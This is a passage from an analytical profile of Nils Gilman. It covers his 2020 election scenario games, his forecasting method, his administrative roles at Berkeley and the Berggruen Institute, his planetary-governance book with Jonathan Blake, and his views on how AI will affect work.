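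One organiser gave a gloomier summary in *Getting from November to January* (The American Interest, 2020), writing that every scenario except the Biden landslide produced a constitutional crisis lasting until the inauguration. That is true of the two games that ended with rival presidents, but in the narrow Biden win Congress settled the matter on January 6, and the project's report calls the transition "ultimately successful".

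In all four games Trump's team began by casting doubt on the result. The organisers concluded that a president who ignored convention would have a large advantage, because he could use the Justice Department and other agencies to help his campaign. They thought the side that moved first and told the more convincing story could win a close contest, however the courts ruled. They urged journalists to prepare the public for a slow count, state officials to plan for disputes, and campaigners to get ready for large peaceful protests.

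Conservative groups saw the project as a plot. Judicial Watch's *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020) presented the report as a plan to take power outside the lawful process. Its *Left Threatens Violence Over Election Loss* mocked the report as "ostensibly non-partisan", and Gatestone Institute's *How to Steal an Election* called it a disinformation campaign. Brooks wrote in a *Washington Post* article, excerpted in Election Law Blog's *Rosa Brooks WaPo opinion piece*, that she and her colleagues thought identifying the most serious risks might be the best way to avert a disaster. The report said that the project took no side on how people should vote.

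The charge of a plot is weak, since the organisers themselves published the Biden team's moves, some of which were among the most extreme in the games. Their advice to prepare for a "street fight, not a legal battle" did make the charge easier to believe. The complaint about partisanship is stronger. Some of the best-known Republicans who took part, such as David Frum and William Kristol, were prominent opponents of Trump, so the group could include both parties and still have few people who thought as the president's supporters did. The organisers openly saw Trump as the main threat and directed most of their recommendations at him.

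It is fair to compare the organisers' forecasts with what happened, even though scenario planners often say that they do not predict. The organisers wrote that they expected a chaotic election "with a high degree of likelihood" and that Trump would probably contest the result.

Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232 and by more than seven million popular votes. The result was closest to the game with a clear Biden win, but Trump then behaved more as he had in the game with a narrow one. He alleged fraud, pressed state officials to overturn the result and looked to the January 6 session of Congress. In the game with the unclear result, Republican officials had claimed that Vice President Mike Pence could accept or reject electors as he wished, as Trump demanded he do in January 2021. Players in the game with a clear Biden win had not expected Trump to turn to the state legislatures after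 losing by so much.

The exercises were less accurate about institutions. Players often persuaded a legislature or governor to send rival electors, though the organisers questioned how realistic this was. After the real election, no legislature or governor did so, and Trump's supporters had to draw up unofficial lists. The organisers had also chosen not to play out the lawsuits in detail, but judges mattered a great deal, rejecting nearly all of Trump's cases. The report warned repeatedly of street violence, but none of its four games included a mob storming the Capitol.

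Two conservative think tanks, the Texas Public Policy Foundation and the Claremont Institute, ran similar exercises and concluded that the constitutional order would hold. It held in the sense that Biden took office on schedule, but Gilman and Brooks's group gave the better warning of what would happen before then. Some of this was easy to foresee, since Trump had already refused to promise to accept defeat. It was harder and more useful to identify Pence and the January 6 count as weak points.

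### Structured anticipation

In his 2026 essay on thinking historically about the future, Gilman tries to identify what historians and scenario planners have in common. He argues that every historical outcome has three kinds of cause: structure (slow, large forces such as population change, technology and the wealth of nations), agency (the choices of people and organisations) and contingency (accident). He complains that social theorists from Marx to Pierre Bourdieu have argued endlessly about structure and agency and treated accident as noise.

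His example is the coronavirus that appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. The structural causes of what followed included weakened public health agencies in the United States and decades of research on mRNA vaccines. Choices by leaders such as Trump and his adviser Anthony Fauci also affected what happened. But neither structural causes nor anyone's decisions made the virus appear just as Trump was seeking re-election and the vaccine technology had become ready to use. If it had appeared a few years earlier, the United States would have had a different president and no quick vaccine.

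Gilman calls his method for thinking about the future "structured anticipation". The planner first identifies the large forces now at work, which for Gilman include climate change, the relative decline of the United States and large language models, and what is uncertain about them. The planner then writes scenarios in which different choices and accidents affect those forces. In 2018, for example, a planner could not have known when a pandemic would come, but could have worked out its effects in an election year, with and without a vaccine.

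Gilman accepts Brand's warning that people will take a scenario seriously only if it seems plausible, but the actual future may be one that nobody would have found plausible. He calls the range of futures that a society can take seriously the "Schwartz Window", after Peter Schwartz, and thinks the main use of scenarios is to widen it.

The method has no rule for deciding how much weight each kind of cause deserves. Historians disagree about this too, but they know the outcome of the events they study. The method is also hard to prove wrong, because a planner can blame any surprise on accident. Whether something counts as structure or accident depends partly on the question. Gilman told Roueché that a far deadlier pandemic is certain to come, perhaps in a century, so in his view only its timing is a matter of chance.

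That kind of chance also affected his election project. He and Brooks founded it in the month the first patients fell ill in Wuhan. By the time the players met in June 2020, the pandemic had led many states to expand postal voting, and the slow count of postal ballots gave Trump's team its main line of attack in several games. If the players had met six months earlier, they would probably have given postal ballots a much smaller part.

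## Running institutions: the Berkeley chancellor's office and the Berggruen Institute

Gilman returned to Berkeley in about 2013 as founding executive director of the research institute Social Science Matrix. In 2014 he became associate chancellor and chief of staff to Nicholas Dirks, an anthropologist and historian of India who had taken over as chancellor the year before.

### The chancellor's office

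According to Meeting of the Minds, Gilman advised Dirks on strategy and was responsible for organising the chancellor's office. He was also a key adviser on the Berkeley Global Campus at Richmond Bay, a forty-year plan to develop university land in nearby Richmond, where Berkeley and foreign universities would offer joint graduate degrees. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Berkeley studies international education campus in Richmond* (2015) described a site with more geese than people and a history of pollution, but enough room to increase Berkeley's classroom and office space by half.

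Berkeley never built the Global Campus in Richmond. The Advocate's *UC Berkeley suspends Global Campus project in Richmond* (2016) put the cost at $3 billion, at a time when the university had a $150 million deficit. Ioffee, in *Richmond*, reported that Dirks suspended the project indefinitely about a week after announcing that he would step down. In his resignation letter, which appears in SFBay's *Cal chancellor Nicholas Dirks resigns*, he left Berkeley's "financial and institutional challenges" to a successor. By then, some observers thought nobody could govern Berkeley, according to The World of Higher Education Podcast's *Chair to Chancellor*. Gilman's advice on Richmond isn't public, so the project's failure reveals little about his judgment.

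He told Roueché that his great frustration at Berkeley was being "held responsible for things over which we had not been given authority". He gave no example, but a dispute from his last months there fits. In January 2017 faculty members wrote to Dirks and Gilman asking them to cancel a talk by the right-wing commentator Milo Yiannopoulos, whom a student Republican group had invited (*Open letters calling for cancellation of Milo Yiannopoulos event*, The Daily Cal, 2017). The administration refused. On the night of the talk a riot broke out, the university called the event off for safety, and critics accused it of suppressing free speech. The office had some authority here, for instance over campus security, but it could not choose the speaker, and the First Amendment leaves a public university like Berkeley little room to ban one for his views.

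Gilman says the job shaped his thinking about "decision rights", the authority to decide particular matters. He wants organisations to place this authority at the right level of their hierarchy, and he later applied the same idea to governments.

### Berggruen's institute

The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the journalist Nathan Gardels founded the Berggruen Institute in 2010, after the financial crisis. Berggruen's fortune largely pays for it. The Institute spent about $19 million in 2022, when it had 30 staff, and its endowment had reached $1 billion by 2024. The Institute's *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world* lists centres in Los Angeles, Beijing and Venice, a $1 million annual philosophy prize, and a council of former heads of government and technology executives that has met Xi Jinping.

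When Gilman met Berggruen in 2017, he asked how Berggruen wanted people to remember the Institute in fifty years. Berggruen said he wanted it to be a place where the most interesting people asked the most interesting questions. Gilman admired the answer because, as he told Roueché, most patrons have a specific idea to promote. Even so, the Institute has long pressed for changes to California's government, and it promotes "universal basic capital", a policy for sharing the wealth of the digital economy.

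The Berggruen Institute's founders had assumed that it needed only to connect people who had good ideas with the world's governance problems. The Brexit vote and Trump's election in 2016 persuaded them that political institutions were in much worse condition than they had thought. They decided to develop ideas of their own and hired Gilman to build a research programme. As first vice president for programs, he led a growing team under the Institute's president, the sociologist Craig Calhoun. According to the Institute's announcement, he would also have time for his own research and writing.

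Gilman next became senior vice president, according to a School of International Futures biography, and then chief operating officer. In that post he ran the Institute day to day and still led its research, according to the Hoover Institution. He was also deputy editor of *Noema*. The Institute started the publication in 2014 as *The WorldPost*, first with HuffPost and later with the *Washington Post*, and renamed it in 2020. By May 2025 he was executive editor of Berggruen Press as well.

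In 2026 he became a senior advisor. Neither he nor the Institute seems to have given a public reason. He kept his post at *Noema*. The Berggruen Institute's *A global network of thinkers navigating change through ideas* lists a lecture he gave at the Venice centre that June on world order and Europe's part in it.

### Governing what states cannot

Gilman's main intellectual work at the Institute is *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), which he wrote with Jonathan Blake, a political scientist who directs research in the Institute's planetary programme. The title comes from a poem W. H. Auden published in 1940.

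*Children of a Modest Star*, by Blake and Gilman, depends on a distinction between "global" and "planetary". Global flows are things people move on purpose, such as goods, money and ideas. Planetary processes are physical and biological, and nobody intends them. Gilman's examples include viruses, plastic in the oceans and debris in orbit. The two overlap, since the coronavirus travelled on passenger flights and much of the carbon in the air comes from trade. The book therefore treats Covid as an event in both biological history and the history of human connections. It has been hard to persuade people to accept the word "planetary". Jane Harman, a former congresswoman with long experience of intelligence oversight, told Gilman that she loved the idea but hated the term.

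The distinction matters because existing institutions, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations climate convention, answer to member states that each look after their own interests. The climate convention calls for the widest possible cooperation but also reaffirms every state's right to exploit its own resources, which include coal and oil. Blake and Gilman conclude in *Governing for the planet* that such bodies reproduce national politics on a larger scale.

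Blake and Gilman's alternative is planetary subsidiarity, which gives each problem to the smallest body able to handle it. They adapt it from an old principle in Catholic social teaching and European Union law. They argue that the present system has no institutions able to act for the planet as a whole, and that most local governments lack the money or authority to deal with local problems. The second criticism is close to Gilman's complaint about Berkeley. They would move power from national governments up to new planetary bodies and down to cities and regions. National governments would keep the problems that suit their size.

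They want each planetary body to deal with one problem and have only the powers that problem requires. They do not want a world government, which would have broad powers over everything, although the Vienna institute IWM called a 2024 podcast with Gilman *Why Do We Need a World Government, Nils Gilman?*

Pandemics are their clearest case. After Covid, WHO members began negotiating a treaty that would have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens. Poorer countries feared that they would pay for the monitoring and that rich countries would hoard the resulting vaccines. Governments also refused to give the WHO new authority, and the talks missed their May 2024 deadline. Blake and Gilman propose a Planetary Pandemic Agency that could monitor outbreaks anywhere and enforce preventive measures, which the WHO cannot do. One Earth's *Children of a Modest Star and the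 search for governance* adds that the agency would coordinate vaccines and regulate deforestation and the wildlife trade, through which animal viruses can reach people. National and local governments would presumably still run hospitals and decide when to close schools.

In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement that reaffirmed national sovereignty and left the rules on sharing pathogens to a later annex. Blake and Gilman had expected something like this, writing that diplomats might still agree on a treaty but could not govern pandemics effectively while sovereignty came first. The Berggruen Institute's *New Governance Institutions for Pandemic Risk* (2025) pointed out that no institution yet produced even a combined, forward-looking assessment of pandemic risk.

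Subsidiarity does not specify who decides that a smaller body has failed. In early 2020 many governments believed they could manage the virus alone. An agency with the power to overrule them would need their consent in advance. Republican US senators were already calling the much weaker draft treaty an intolerable infringement of sovereignty.

### Objections and reviews

In November 2024 the Institute presented these ideas at a Planetary Summit in a Venetian palazzo. Holly Jean Buck, a speaker who studies conservative rural communities, said the event was exactly what those communities fear, a room of technocrats making decisions for them.

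When Roueché raised the point, Gilman acknowledged that the Institute had "an unquestionably elite theory of change", but said that deep change usually needs pressure from above and below. He cited the American civil rights movement, in which Thurgood Marshall fought segregation through the courts and Martin Luther King led marches. This is a reasonable account of how reforms succeed, but it doesn't answer Buck's objection. The civil rights lawyers were working for people who wanted segregation to end, whereas the communities Buck studies have not asked for planetary institutions. Blake and Gilman have a better reply in their book, where they propose giving local governments more power than they have now. Even so, a rural county would have to accept a pandemic agency's orders on the matters the agency controlled.

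Ngaire Woods, an Oxford scholar of global governance, told the summit that people across the West would now rather hold on to what is local and certain than think on a planetary scale. Gilman's answer was to wait, and he compared his position with that of the economist Milton Friedman, whose *Capitalism and Freedom* was far outside the academic mainstream in the early 1960s but who had won a Nobel Prize and great influence over policy by the 1980s. Gilman took from Friedman the view that a policy intellectual keeps ideas alive until the impossible comes to seem inevitable. He expects that a pandemic far deadlier than Covid will eventually persuade people that he is right. He acknowledged that new technology might solve these problems first and that he might be "whistling past the political graveyard".

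The comparison with Friedman is flattering, since most ideas that are out of step with their time stay that way. Friedman also had an easier task, because a finance minister could adopt his policies without giving up any of the state's powers, while Gilman's plan requires states to give some up. A worse pandemic would not necessarily help, because in 2020 governments closed their borders and competed for masks and vaccines. Even Gardels, in his sympathetic Noema essay *The Third Great Decentering*, concedes that nobody has yet reconciled national identity with binding planetary ties.

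Outside reviewers disagreed about the book in Sluga, Dalby and colleagues' *Roundtable XXVI-24* (2025), a set of reviews by historians and scholars of international relations. Stefanie Fishel found it accessible and useful for teaching, while Sabine Selchow thought its unanswered questions outweighed its solution. Glenda Sluga noted that it contained little about capitalism or indigenous ideas of the planet. In their reply, Blake and Gilman acknowledged that they had left many practical questions open.

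Simon Dalby welcomed the book and cited the repair of the ozone layer in support, since that effort focused on changing industrial practices. But sovereign states negotiated the ozone treaty in the ordinary way, so the case also counts against the claim that such states cannot manage planetary problems. States may succeed when substitutes are cheap and few industries stand to lose, as with ozone-damaging chemicals, but fail with fossil fuels, where those conditions don't hold.

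City Journal's reviewer was more hostile, arguing that if the coronavirus passed to people from a wild animal, it is hard to see how any national government could have stopped it. The reviewer also doubted that a planetary agency would have done better. This is a fair objection to any promise of prevention, but it is weaker against the case for early detection, because the WHO's investigators had only the access that China chose to give them.

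### What he has said about AI

Gilman came to AI through governance and work. In the *Noema* essay *Governing In The Planetary Age*, he and Blake called for a new planetary institution for technological risks, alongside stronger ones for climate and health. In his 2026 essay on structured anticipation, Gilman counted large language models among the deep forces of the period because they are "restructuring the economics of cognition".

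In an April 2026 essay, *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, Gilman considers what this might mean for jobs. He starts from the economic rule that when one of two things needed to make a product becomes cheap, the other becomes more valuable. Computers made bookkeeping cheap, and analysis and dealing with people became more valuable. Language models are now making text and code cheap, so he expects employers to pay for judgment, by which he means choosing among many machine-made options, winning trust and negotiating. A lawyer might let a model draft a contract but would still have to sense which clause will cause political trouble. Gilman calls the result the "judgment economy" and thinks a broad education prepares people for it better than a narrow technical one.

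He disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had said in February that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within eighteen months. But Gilman worried that companies would probably cut junior jobs first, and those are the jobs in which people learn judgment by watching senior colleagues. He also expects political revolt if a few owners keep the profits while millions lose good salaries. On this point he borrowed Gardels's question, "who will own the robots?" The Institute's universal basic capital is one answer.

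He discussed the essay with Matthew Sheffield on Flux in May 2026. Gilman said he used AI heavily in his research but always checked its output because models still sometimes invented articles, though less often than before. He rejected the view that the models are a mere trick, because much office writing doesn't need to be elegant or original.

He also talked about skills that people lose when they rely on a tool. He used to build a mental map of each city he moved to and, after years of carrying a phone, doubts he could do it as well now. He did not mourn the Knowledge, the test for which London cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, because a driver with a mapping app can start overnight. He spoke of the test as a thing of the past, but London still requires it of black-cab drivers. He was more cautious about law, where a mistake is far more serious than a slow taxi ride.

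Gilman relied on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for his account of what models cannot do. She says they lack embodied knowledge. Gilman explained that a model has no body to place it in the world, so it can produce coherent sentences without checking them against the things they describe. He thought this was a major source of its errors. As an example of human judgment, he described interviewing a contractor, whom he wanted to look in the eye before giving her the keys to his house.

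Gilman qualified these limits with "yet" or "at this stage", and models were already less cut off from the world than his explanation suggests. Sheffield pointed out that chatbots now search the web. By late 2026 AI programming agents could also run the code they wrote, see whether it worked and fix it. Both abilities let a model test some of its output against something outside its own text, though neither gives it a body. Gilman had also written in April that AI lacked the "stable and robust world model" needed to understand consequences. He told Sheffield that Yann LeCun, who had left Meta to start his own company, was trying to build AI that has one, and that nobody yet knew whether it would work.

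Gilman told Sheffield that the tasks models do well rarely make up a whole job. Programmers, for example, also find out what customers want and decide what to build first. In the essay, such work stays with people, but in the conversation he thought AI would probably make it cheap too in time. By late 2026, agents could carry a programming task through many steps with little help, so software will probably be an early test of his forecast.

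Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by 2026, but they test only part of what Gilman said about driving, because they have no freight to look after. His essay drew on a 2018 Berkeley study of truck drivers, who, besides driving, deal with breakdowns, secure cargo, negotiate with warehouse managers and deter thieves by being there.

Near the end of the essay, Gilman asks whether judgment will be enough to protect jobs from AI for good, and leaves the question open. He admits that AI may well learn to do everything the essay says it can't do yet, and treats that uncertainty as a further reason for people to stay flexible.
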